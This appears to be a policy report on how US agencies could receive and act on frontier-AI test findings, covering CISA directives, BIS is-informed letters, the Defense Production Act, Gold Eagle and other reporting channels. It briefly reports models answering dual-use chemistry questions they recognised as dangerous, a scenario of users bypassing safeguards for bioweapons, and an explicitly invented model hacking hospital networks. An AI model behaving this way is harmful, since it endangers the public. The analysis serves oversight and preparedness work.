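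In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, senior fellow Vinh Nguyen considers the definition of a covered frontier model the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out. It is hard partly because the systems are probabilistic and increasingly autonomous, so a single test may not capture what they can do. De Mooy suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but adding a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. However, a crude screen could miss an efficient model that was unusually good at hacking.

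### Outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to notice if the benchmark is flawed. The paper somewhat overstates the NSA's role, since the executive order has the Treasury and CISA develop the benchmark and threshold too. The law firm Wiley reads the order the same way in *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. Still, everyone involved is inside the government, and the Treasury and CISA may defer to the NSA because it probably has the most cyber expertise.

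The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run organisations that do long-term research for a government sponsor. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision.

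These centres would be independent of AI companies but less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. They could still catch technical mistakes, which is the federation's main concern, but they might find it awkward to tell a sponsor that its threshold was wrong.

The federation concedes that another assessor would take more time and resources, but calls this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff, which would save months of setup. Each assessment would still take time. If a designation came two weeks late, officials could lose two weeks of their early access unless the developer agreed to wait. To limit the delay, the assessors could check the benchmark itself a few times a year and review individual models only when the result was close.

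### Building a test around an agency's question

Agencies can also get more useful findings by helping to choose the test. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with CAISSI. Scale asked the government which national security area to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

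DualChem has 600 questions, on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules, whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. Older benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. Experts selected DualChem's questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale keeps the data private so that models can't learn the answers in training.

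Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They were typically right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. Their judgments of how dangerous a question was differed significantly from the experts', and they usually answered even the questions they had recognised as dual-use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

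An official can do more with this than with a general chemistry score. It suggests a company can't fix the problem just by teaching its model to recognise dangerous questions, because the model may recognise them and answer anyway. The test is less informative about uplift, which Scale also wanted to study, because a model's accuracy doesn't show how much a beginner would achieve with it. Someone who can't tell which two-thirds of the answers are correct might get nowhere, or might need only one correct answer.

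This approach is also slow. Scale and the centre announced their partnership in February 2025, 20 months before the benchmark appeared. Scale says it could repeat the process in any area the government cares about, and it has a commercial interest in doing so. Agencies would have to commission such tests well before they expected to need them.

### An illustration: one finding written twice

The model, the software and all the numbers in this example are invented. Here is a bad version of a finding:

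> Larch-2 performs significantly better on offensive cyber tasks than the previous best model, scoring 61.3% on our exploit benchmark against 44.8%. This raises serious national security concerns, and agencies should remain vigilant.

An official reading this would know that a number had gone up, and would have to phone the testers to learn anything else. A better version is longer, but it would save the phone call:

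> Larch-2 can break into hospital networks that run an unpatched copy of Corvane, a remote-access program. In our tests it reached the patient records in 7 of 10 attempts, with no human help after the first instruction. The best public model managed this once in 10 attempts with its safeguards off, and refused with them on. Two colleagues with no security training did as well with Larch-2 as our specialists did, but we don't put much weight on a test of two people. We are confident about the break-in itself because a second team repeated it. Nobody was watching our test network for intruders, and we expect Larch-2 would succeed less often against a hospital that monitors its network. We have not tested other remote-access programs. The developer plans to publish the weights on 14 March, 19 days from now, and nobody can recall them after that. Other developers will probably match this ability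 in three to six months, so a delay would give hospitals time to patch but wouldn't remove the threat. These results bear on whether CISA urges hospitals to install the Corvane patch before 14 March, and whether the government asks the developer to wait until most hospitals have installed it.

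## Which agency can act, by what power and how fast

In the invented Larch-2 example, CISA could urge hospitals to install the Corvane patch but could not order them to. If the Department of Veterans Affairs ran Corvane in its own hospitals, however, CISA could order the department to install the patch by a deadline, because the department is a civilian federal agency.

### The main powers

Egan and colleagues list most of the powers in this table. Congress created nearly all of them with something other than AI in mind.

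| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | Whom it binds | How fast it works | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency directive | CISA | An active and substantial cyber threat to federal systems | Civilian federal agencies and companies that run systems for them | Hours or days | Other private networks; military and intelligence systems |
| Binding operational directive | CISA | A widespread weakness or known risk in federal systems | The same agencies and companies | A few days to a month | The same limits |
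| Orders on national security systems | NSA | A cyber threat to those systems | Agencies that run military and intelligence systems | Probably similar to CISA's directives | All other networks |
| Is-informed letter | BIS | A risk that BIS sees in particular exports | The company that receives it | At once | Dealings with no foreign party |
| Published export rule | BIS | A national security or foreign policy concern | Everyone who exports the item | Slower than a letter, because BIS has to define the item | The same limit |
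| Defense Production Act | The president | A national defence need | US companies | No fixed period | Expires 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The president | A declared emergency that comes at least largely from abroad | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals with the foreign parties named | Once the president declares the emergency and issues an order | "Informational materials"; purely domestic dealings |
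| Ordinary rulemaking | Any agency with a suitable statute | The agency's own proposal, or an order from Congress | Everyone the statute covers | Two to three years | The limits of the statute |
| Expedited rulemaking | The same agencies | "Good cause" to skip public comment | The same people | Much faster, since comments can come afterwards or not at all | The limits of the statute, and a court may reject the agency's reasons |

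CISA probably has the best mix of speed and legal certainty. In 2024 it ordered civilian agencies to disconnect a company's VPN, a product for connecting to a network remotely, within two days of the maker disclosing a critical flaw. But the law requires it to use the least intrusive means it can, for the shortest practicable period, and its orders can't conflict with NIST's guidelines. CISA publishes its directives and encourages private companies to follow them.

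The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare an emergency and so activate more than 130 other legal powers. Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which was the main power in 65 of the 71 emergencies that Egan and colleagues count. They think it might be important for keeping American AI away from hostile states. It is poorly suited to a danger that begins with an American company and its American customers.

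An agency with good cause to hurry can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency invites comments. It can also issue a direct final rule, but agencies reserve these for uncontroversial changes because they often promise to withdraw the rule if they receive even one adverse comment. Direct final rules are therefore a poor fit for frontier AI, where a rule would receive many adverse comments.

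Nearly all the fast powers cover the government's own computers or dealings with foreigners. None of them clearly allows an agency to stop an American company from offering a dangerous model to Americans.

The Defense Production Act doesn't fill this gap. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I of the Act lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put those contracts ahead of other work. The president might use it to get an AI company's help with urgent repairs, but ordering a company to do government work is very different from ordering it to withdraw a product.

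The Defense Production Act is in force again but may lapse again in December. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress revived it that November until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defence bill then extended it to 30 September, and a stopgap funding act extended it to 11 December, according to the text in the Congressional Record (2026). President Trump signed the stopgap act on 2 September. A few provisions never expire, but section 705, the power to demand information from industry, expires with the rest of the act.

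A House bill would renew the act until 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. An alarming test result would then no longer be enough to invoke Title I unless the president declared an emergency over it. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August.

### The is-informed letter

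BIS usually controls an export by publishing a rule that lists which items need a licence and for which destinations. A company that wants to export such an item applies for a licence, and BIS reviews the application along with the departments of State, Defense and Energy.

BIS can impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule by sending a company an is-informed letter. The letter privately notifies that one company that certain exports now need a licence, even if they didn't the day before. This isn't a ban, but the effect may be much the same for a company that has to stop exporting until it gets a licence.

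BIS's authority to send these letters comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS writes under that act. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers that may be involved in weapons of mass destruction. The letters often come before a broader public rule, which lets BIS stop the sales it is most worried about while it works out what the rule should cover.

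In June 2026, the Commerce Department cited two provisions in a letter to Anthropic about two of the company's models. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

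The second provision fits badly, because the letter covered foreigners from every country, including, for example, a Canadian accountant using the model to check a spreadsheet. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

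BIS can send the letter without sign-off from State, Defense or Energy because those departments review licence applications, and a letter involves no application. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, drew this distinction at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). BIS can still consult the other departments, and if the company later applies for a licence, they review the application as usual.

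A restriction is therefore easier to impose than to remove. Commerce can create the licence requirement alone, but the company may need four departments to review its application unless Commerce withdraws or narrows the letter.

Skipping the other departments saves time, which could matter a great deal in an emergency, but it also removes a chance to catch a mistake. The Energy Department's laboratories, for instance, might know that a supposedly new capability was already easy to get elsewhere.

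If BIS sends a letter instead of publishing a rule, only the company that receives it learns which capabilities worry the government, and other developers don't know to change their plans. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler replied to similar complaints that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security.

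*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) adds that a letter avoids the delay of public notice and comment. This advantage is limited because the 2018 act already exempts most export rules from that procedure. The harder part of writing a public rule is probably defining which models it covers. Once BIS has done that, Mayer Brown suggests a middle course of publishing a control in 0Y521, a temporary category for items that don't yet have a permanent place on the control list.

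### Is access to a hosted model an export?

Suppose someone in Toronto sends a question to a model in a Virginia data centre and gets an answer. The model stays in Virginia, and lawyers disagree about whether its owner has exported anything. If the owner hasn't, a letter restricting foreign access has a weak legal basis.

If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office, US export regulations treat this as an export to the engineer's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". It requires a "release" of technology or source code, which is why much of the argument is about whether using a model releases either.

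Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its outputs and access to it. The weights are the easiest to treat as technology, but customers of a hosted model never receive them. A control on weights would therefore mainly affect the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might fix the problem.

The case against treating access as an export is strong. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website in June, according to Mayer Brown. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release.

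Commerce could answer that a user with enough access can eventually copy the model. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the deemed-export rule already treats a similar case differently. It excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat with a model one.

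The government would probably do better to base its argument on a model's outputs. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model writes a working cyberattack for a foreign customer, the customer has received something that may well meet this definition. The June letter instead named two whole models, without specifying which controlled items their answers might help someone build. A future letter could be more specific, but it would then cover far less of what people do with a model.

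Opponents also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which would let BIS control remote access to items already under export control. They argue that Congress would not need the bill if BIS already had that power. This is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. The bill was still pending at the end of June.

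Treasury's sanctions under IEEPA already cover some cloud services for Russia. But the Berman Amendment stops presidents from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

No court has settled the question. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued over the June letter on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case in early July after the government lifted the restrictions (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

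Officials can therefore expect a letter to work quickly if the company decides to comply, as Anthropic did within hours. They shouldn't rely on it if the company goes to court, although a judge might take weeks to rule, and by then the letter may have given them the time they needed.

### How the speeds compare with AI progress

An emergency directive takes hours or days, while an ordinary rule takes two to three years. The public comment period is typically about 60 days. Drafting, review by other agencies and answering the comments take up most of the remaining time, so shortening the comment period alone would not save much time.

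Congress is usually slow too. It took over a year to pass the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories. It can move quickly when enough members are frightened. In March 2020, the CARES Act went from the start of negotiations to the president's signature in just over a week, but a model's test score is unlikely to frighten Congress as much as the pandemic did.

Even planning takes long enough for AI to change. In the 180 days it took to write the AI Action Plan, the length of the software tasks that models could complete nearly tripled. The best model score on SimpleBench, a basic reasoning test on which ordinary people still outperformed models, rose from 41.7% to 62.4%.

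Egan and colleagues also make a comparison over a period closer to the length of a rulemaking. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete software tasks that take a person about five minutes. GPT-5, released about two and a half years later, could complete tasks that take 2 hours and 17 minutes, roughly 27 times as long. If an agency had proposed a rule when GPT-4 came out and worked at the usual pace, it might have finished by the time GPT-5 came out, and any details based on what GPT-4 could do would have been badly out of date.

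Rulemaking can still help with AI. A rule requiring developers to report serious incidents, for example, could remain useful through many generations of models. But an agency that wants to respond to one model's capabilities needs a power that works within weeks, because other developers may match the model in four to eight months.

The figures also leave out the time officials spend deciding what to do. CISA can give agencies two days to disconnect a product, but that helps little if the finding has sat in someone's inbox for a month. Officials can save some of this time by preparing response plans.

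### A model that finds software flaws at scale

If testers discover that an unreleased American model can find thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, they should tell CISA first. The most urgent job is to repair the software, and CISA can order civilian federal agencies to make repairs.

Since an emergency directive about one product would not be enough, CISA might do better with a binding operational directive that shortened the deadlines for all critical repairs, and then use emergency directives for the worst flaws. It would have to decide which flaws agencies should fix first, because they can't fix thousands at once.

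The NSA should hear next, ideally the same day, so that it can give similar orders for military and intelligence systems. If NSA staff ran the test, they would call CISA themselves. After that, the testers or CISA should tell the departments that work with particular industries, such as the Treasury for banks and the Energy Department for power companies. If the developer is about to offer the model abroad, BIS needs to know.

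Private companies would also need to tell the government and each other about attacks they saw. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some lawsuits when they do. That protection expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it, and banks, utilities and other industries want it extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

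CISA can't order a private hospital or bank to repair its software. Some industries have regulators with their own cybersecurity rules, but no agency can set a repair deadline for the whole economy. The developer might agree to delay the model's release while people make repairs, but if it refuses, no agency has a clear power to stop it from selling the model to Americans.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would fill only part of this second gap. It would let CISA order frontier developers to build in a way to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to CyberScoop. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, could order developers to use it after a catastrophic incident (TechRepublic, *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). In this example, the testers have found the danger before any incident, so that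 order would come too late.

### A model that helps with pathogens

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) considers a scenario in which users bypass a public model's safeguards and use it to develop biological weapons. It recommends that the government clarify which agency is responsible for what in AI emergencies. Executive Order 14409 has since clarified some of these responsibilities for cyber capability, but not for biology.

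It is therefore less clear whom the testers should tell first, but BIS is probably the best choice because it has the only fast power that might reach the model itself. An is-informed letter would also be easier to justify here than it was in June, since preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction is a normal use of such letters. The dispute over hosted access would remain, though the government could cite specific dangerous answers.

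The Department of Health and Human Services should hear immediately afterwards. It oversees laboratories that work with many dangerous pathogens, and its experts could help judge whether the model's advice would work. It could also start preparing tests and treatments. The department can declare a public health emergency, but only in response to a disease or an attack, so a model's answers alone would not justify one. Homeland Security and the Defense Department would also need to know. So would the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, because someone has to decide who is in charge.

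The gap is larger than in the software example. People can't be protected from a weapon in two weeks, the way software can be patched, so restricting the model matters more, but BIS can restrict only foreigners' access. In June that restriction took Anthropic's models offline for everyone, because the company couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones. A company that checked its customers' nationality could comply with the same letter and keep serving Americans, including any who wanted to make a weapon.

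If the developer had already published the weights, even BIS might have nothing to control. The export regulations generally exempt widely available software, and people who had downloaded the model would keep their copies in any case.

### A foreign model that has caught up

If government testers find that a new Chinese model matches the best American ones, BIS should usually be told first, because it controls the sale of advanced chips to Chinese developers. It can also put a company on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that Americans generally can't supply without a licence.

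But the finding doesn't show how the developer caught up, so it should go next to the intelligence agencies, which may be able to find out. If the developer smuggled in chips, BIS could tighten enforcement. If it distilled an American model, American companies need to detect and block distillation. If it simply had good researchers, new export controls might achieve very little.

CISA and the NSA also need the result to decide whether to keep the model off the networks they protect and whether to prepare for better-equipped attackers. If the model is good at hacking and its developer is about to release the weights, they should hear before BIS does. BIS can't stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights, but CISA can get some systems repaired before the release.

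BIS may also choose not to use its powers. As of July 2026, it had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global. A 2019 executive order based on IEEPA separately lets BIS restrict foreign information technology inside the United States. Four committee chairmen wrote in October 2025 asking it to use that power on several high-risk sectors, and at the July hearing a Republican congressman asked why it still hadn't.

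That separate power is the closest the government has to a way to keep a foreign model out of American businesses. It would probably work best against a service that a Chinese company hosts and sells. It would be much harder to use against weights that anyone can download for free, and a court might decide that the Berman Amendment protects them as informational materials. Adding the developer to the Entity List wouldn't help either, because the list restricts what Americans supply to a company and doesn't stop them from using what it gives away.

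## Routes a finding can take inside the government

No public rule specifies which agency CAISI staff should call first if they find that an American model could help someone make a pathogen. They could use several channels, most of them less than two years old. Each channel reaches a different set of officials, and some handle only one kind of information, such as reports of software flaws or chip smuggling.

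### The reporting duties of 2024

The government once had a written rule, National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed on 24 October 2024. Under it, the AI Safety Institute had to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, and share the risks it found with the national security adviser, other agencies and the developer. The institute also had to send the president a report within 270 days, and at least once a year after that. In each report, it had to summarise its findings, state whether any risks had needed fixing and whether the fixes worked, and assess how good the test methods were.

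Other agencies that ran or paid for safety tests of AI systems also had to share the results with the institute within 30 days of finishing the tests, as far as the rules on classified information allowed. If an Energy Department laboratory had found that a model could provide dangerous information about enriching uranium, for example, the institute should have received that finding within that time.

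The memorandum set deadlines for sending findings but not for responding to them, so the national security adviser could read about a dangerous model and do nothing. The first annual report was due in July 2025, a month after Lutnick had turned the institute into CAISI. Because the reports were for the president, outsiders had no easy way to check whether CAISI sent one.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

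The institute announced the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) on 20 November 2024, presented it as a way to put the memorandum into practice, and chaired it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members. They included the AI office and the NSA from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, CISA from Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from the Department of Health and Human Services.

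The members lend the taskforce experts and equipment. Together they develop new tests and run risk assessments and red-team exercises on subjects from nuclear, biological and cyber risks to conventional military capabilities. This gives the chair access to knowledge that a standards agency doesn't have. For example, a chemist from one of the ten laboratories could tell the testers whether a model's recipe for a nerve agent would work. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced in December 2024 that it was one of the ten (PNNL, 2024).

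The taskforce is also the simplest route for a finding, because some of the people who need the finding help produce it. If an NSA analyst takes part in a test, the NSA doesn't have to wait for someone to send it a report. This can work for classified findings too, since CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments. But the analyst still has to persuade a superior to act on the result, and NIST's announcement does not require any member agency to respond.

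The published lists omit two important agencies, BIS and the Treasury. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a briefing from March, names the same departments as the founding announcement, with CAISI as chair. BIS is absent although it belongs to the same department as CAISI, and so is the Treasury, which three months later became one of the main agencies in AI security. NIST said in May 2026 that participants came from more than ten agencies but did not name the new ones, so BIS or the Treasury may have joined since.

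NIH is a research agency, so if its staff learned through the taskforce that a model could help someone make a pathogen, they would still have to tell the officials who prepare the country for outbreaks.

The taskforce probably still exists, although in June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum that inspired it. The commerce secretary has separately directed CAISI to coordinate evaluations with most of the same departments. The Pentagon's AI office, a founding member of the taskforce, became the Super Intelligence Office in November, but The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that its programmes and partnerships continue as before.

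### The Action Plan's channels

The AI Action Plan asks CAISI to lead evaluations of frontier AI systems, working with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It also asks CAISI to examine adversaries' systems. CAISI has done much of this, including testing unreleased American models and publishing reports on DeepSeek and Kimi. However, the plan doesn't specify who should receive the results or what they should do with them.

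Another recommendation is that the intelligence agencies collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects, in collaboration with CAISI, the Energy Department, the National Security Council and OSTP. This would help CAISI a great deal. Its testers can measure a Chinese model once they have it, but an intelligence report might reveal that the developer has a stronger, unreleased one.

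The government has carried out at least part of this recommendation. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, tells the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States. The only sharing it describes for this analysis is with allies and partners, through a strategy that the State Department is to write. Intelligence agencies can send a report to CAISI without a presidential instruction, but the memorandum gives them no particular reason to.

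The plan calls for the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, to work together on enforcing chip export controls and to watch for places through which smugglers divert chips. BIS could learn through such a channel that a Chinese developer was buying banned chips through a third country, but the channel has no obvious place for a finding that an American model is good at hacking.

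It is unclear how much of that link exists. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, finds that neither the June memorandum nor Executive Order 14409 gives BIS a task. This is only weak evidence that the link is missing, because BIS could be working with intelligence officials on smuggling without a new order.

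Finally, the plan recommends an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Several industries already have centers like this, where companies warn each other about threats. The new center, led by Homeland Security with help from CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office, would send AI security warnings to companies that run critical infrastructure. It would be useful for a finding that hospitals or power companies needed to know about but that no federal agency could order them to act on.

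The AI-ISAC may never have opened. Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury, not Homeland Security, to set up a clearinghouse whose job overlaps with the AI-ISAC's. The order did not mention the AI-ISAC, which would be odd if Homeland Security were already running it.

### The memorandum of June 2026

The June memorandum rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. That ended the requirements that the testing centre report to the president and that the other agencies report to the centre.

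Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* pointed out that a section of the memorandum on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI. The memorandum is addressed to 15 officials, including the head of the government's personnel office but not the commerce secretary, and its public text never mentions the Commerce Department.

The memorandum gave the NSA, the Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies through the NSA's AI Security Center. The partners may share threat intelligence and run joint red-team exercises, so the NSA could learn about a dangerous capability directly from a developer. The NSA and the intelligence director also had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work to the president's science adviser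 and the National Cyber Director for review. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to show those two officials the test results.

Under the memorandum, if an agency keeps a contract with a company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, the head of the agency must tell the science adviser and the national security adviser in writing within 30 days. The 2024 memorandum gave agencies 30 days to share the results of a safety test.

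There may be a secret duty to report dangerous findings. The memorandum ordered a classified annex within 90 days. The public text also defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term, which suggests that the annex does, though the definition may have been left in by mistake.

In practice, CAISI still works with other parts of the government despite the memorandum. Horizon cites reporting that the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations, and Hindustan Times reported in June that CAISI was still testing models internally and coordinating with other agencies. But this cooperation now depends more on whether officials at the NSA and elsewhere find CAISI useful, because the 2024 memorandum no longer obliges them to share their results with it.

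### Gold Eagle, the cybersecurity clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The government launched it under the name Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, 12 days late, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily.

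AI models can find software flaws faster than people can deal with them. If several companies scan the same program, they may all report the same flaw while nobody scans other programs. Under the order published in the Federal Register, the clearinghouse coordinates this scanning, checks that the flaws are real, helps decide which ones to fix first, and coordinates the distribution of patches. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking flaws.

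Reports can come from many industries, and the results go to defenders in the federal government and the private sector. Most of the information is probably unclassified by the time it goes out, because recipients such as small banks couldn't use a classified patch. Nobody has to respond to a Gold Eagle warning by default, but CISA can order civilian federal agencies to act on one.

Some recipients may want to respond but lack the staff. The same order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If that works, a hospital could use a model to look for the kinds of flaws that attackers might find with their own models.

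Gold Eagle handles flaws in software, so a finding about a model only partly fits. In the invented Larch-2 example, the testers could report the Corvane flaw. They would also want to report that a beginner could exploit it with Larch-2 and that the developer would publish the weights in 19 days. Both facts would help Gold Eagle decide how urgent the patch was. But someone else would have to decide whether to ask the developer to wait, and the order doesn't require the clearinghouse to refer that question to them.

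Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises about Gold Eagle overblown, but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that by November, patches for AI-identified flaws had caused a string of outages at banks, airlines, technology companies and federal agencies, though those patches may have had nothing to do with Gold Eagle. Help with prioritising is valuable because an operator that knows which flaws are urgent can take the time to test its other patches properly before installing them.

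Testers may also find it hard to work out whom to contact. The Treasury had little to do with AI policy before 2026. In June, Horizon could find only limited information about which Treasury offices would lead the work, and named three likely ones. Two weeks after the initiative launched, Mayer Brown (2026) still considered key questions about it open.

### The NSA's consultations

The same order creates a narrower channel by requiring the NSA's director to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before designating a covered frontier model. These officials therefore have a good chance of learning about a model with strong hacking abilities before its developer releases it, and CISA's head can start preparing repairs at once.

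The order doesn't list the commerce secretary among those the NSA consults about a particular model. The NSA may consult other Defense Department officials "as appropriate", and it could presumably contact BIS too.

The people in this channel have changed quickly. Sean Cairncross, who helped carry out the order as National Cyber Director, lost that job in November 2026 to Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. CISA was already on its third acting director in June and had lost about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon. A duty to consult survives staff changes better than a habit of phoning each other, but new officials still have to learn how to interpret an NSA finding.

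### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* reports that the task force answers to the president and the White House chief of staff.

The White House has released few details, so most of what outsiders know about the task force's charter comes from press accounts. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: FTC head Andrew Ferguson; Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees research at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are also members. None of the people the article names works at the Commerce Department,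 though the list may be incomplete.

The group has 120 days to send the president a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027. The group is also looking at biosecurity, the water supply and industries such as energy and finance. Its work on biosecurity makes it the only new body created in 2026 with a clear interest in findings about biological weapons.

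The report will go to people with enough authority to direct almost any agency, but its timing depends on a deadline rather than on what testing finds. If CAISI found something alarming in the first week, the task force could alert the president immediately, but the reported charter doesn't appear to require that. The recipients have also changed since the president announced the group, when Susie Wiles was chief of staff. Stephen Miller had replaced her by the time Cairncross left.

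According to the same press account, the charter proposes that the group examine whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. That is a fair concern for anyone who hopes to use the task force as a permanent channel, since a president can dissolve it as easily as he created it.

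The Justice Department has set up its own task force as its main point of contact with Clayton's group. The department created it in a memorandum dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that prosecutors and investigators should notify the task force about AI cases when it asks them to. This could bring in evidence that testers lack, such as how criminals use a model.

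Clayton's group has so far been most visible in its work with companies. On 3 December it met six of them to set deadlines under the September accord. The companies agreed to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

At that meeting, the officials and companies also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". So the group does pass on technical assessments, but this one was reassuring and required no agency to act. A finding that called for an urgent order would test the channel much better.

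### How the channels compare

The table leaves out the 2024 memorandum, which is no longer in force, and CAISI's informal contacts with the White House. It lists the AI-ISAC and the chip channel as the Action Plan describes them.

| Channel | Who sends | Who receives | What sets it off | Classified? | Whose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAINS Taskforce | CAISSI and experts from member agencies | The member agencies | A joint test | Partly | Any developer's |
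| NSA consultations | NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA | A model that may cross the cyber threshold | Mostly | Mainly American |
| Gold Eagle | Companies and agencies that find flaws | Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon, then whoever has to patch | A software flaw | Probably little of it | None directly |
| Intelligence on foreign AI | Intelligence agencies | CAISSI, Energy and the White House under the plan; allies under the June memorandum | A standing instruction to collect it | Mostly | Foreign |
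| Intelligence on smuggled chips | Intelligence agencies | Commerce, including BIS | Signs that someone is diverting chips | Mostly | Foreign, but only the chips behind them |
| AI-ISAC | Homeland Security | Critical infrastructure companies | A threat to AI security | Probably little of it | Any developer's |
| Super Intelligence Force | The task force | The president and the chief of staff | A 120-day deadline | Unknown | Any developer's |

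No public text requires the recipient in any of these channels to act on a finding, or even to explain why it didn't. The closest requirement is the NSA's obligation to consult, which falls on the sender.

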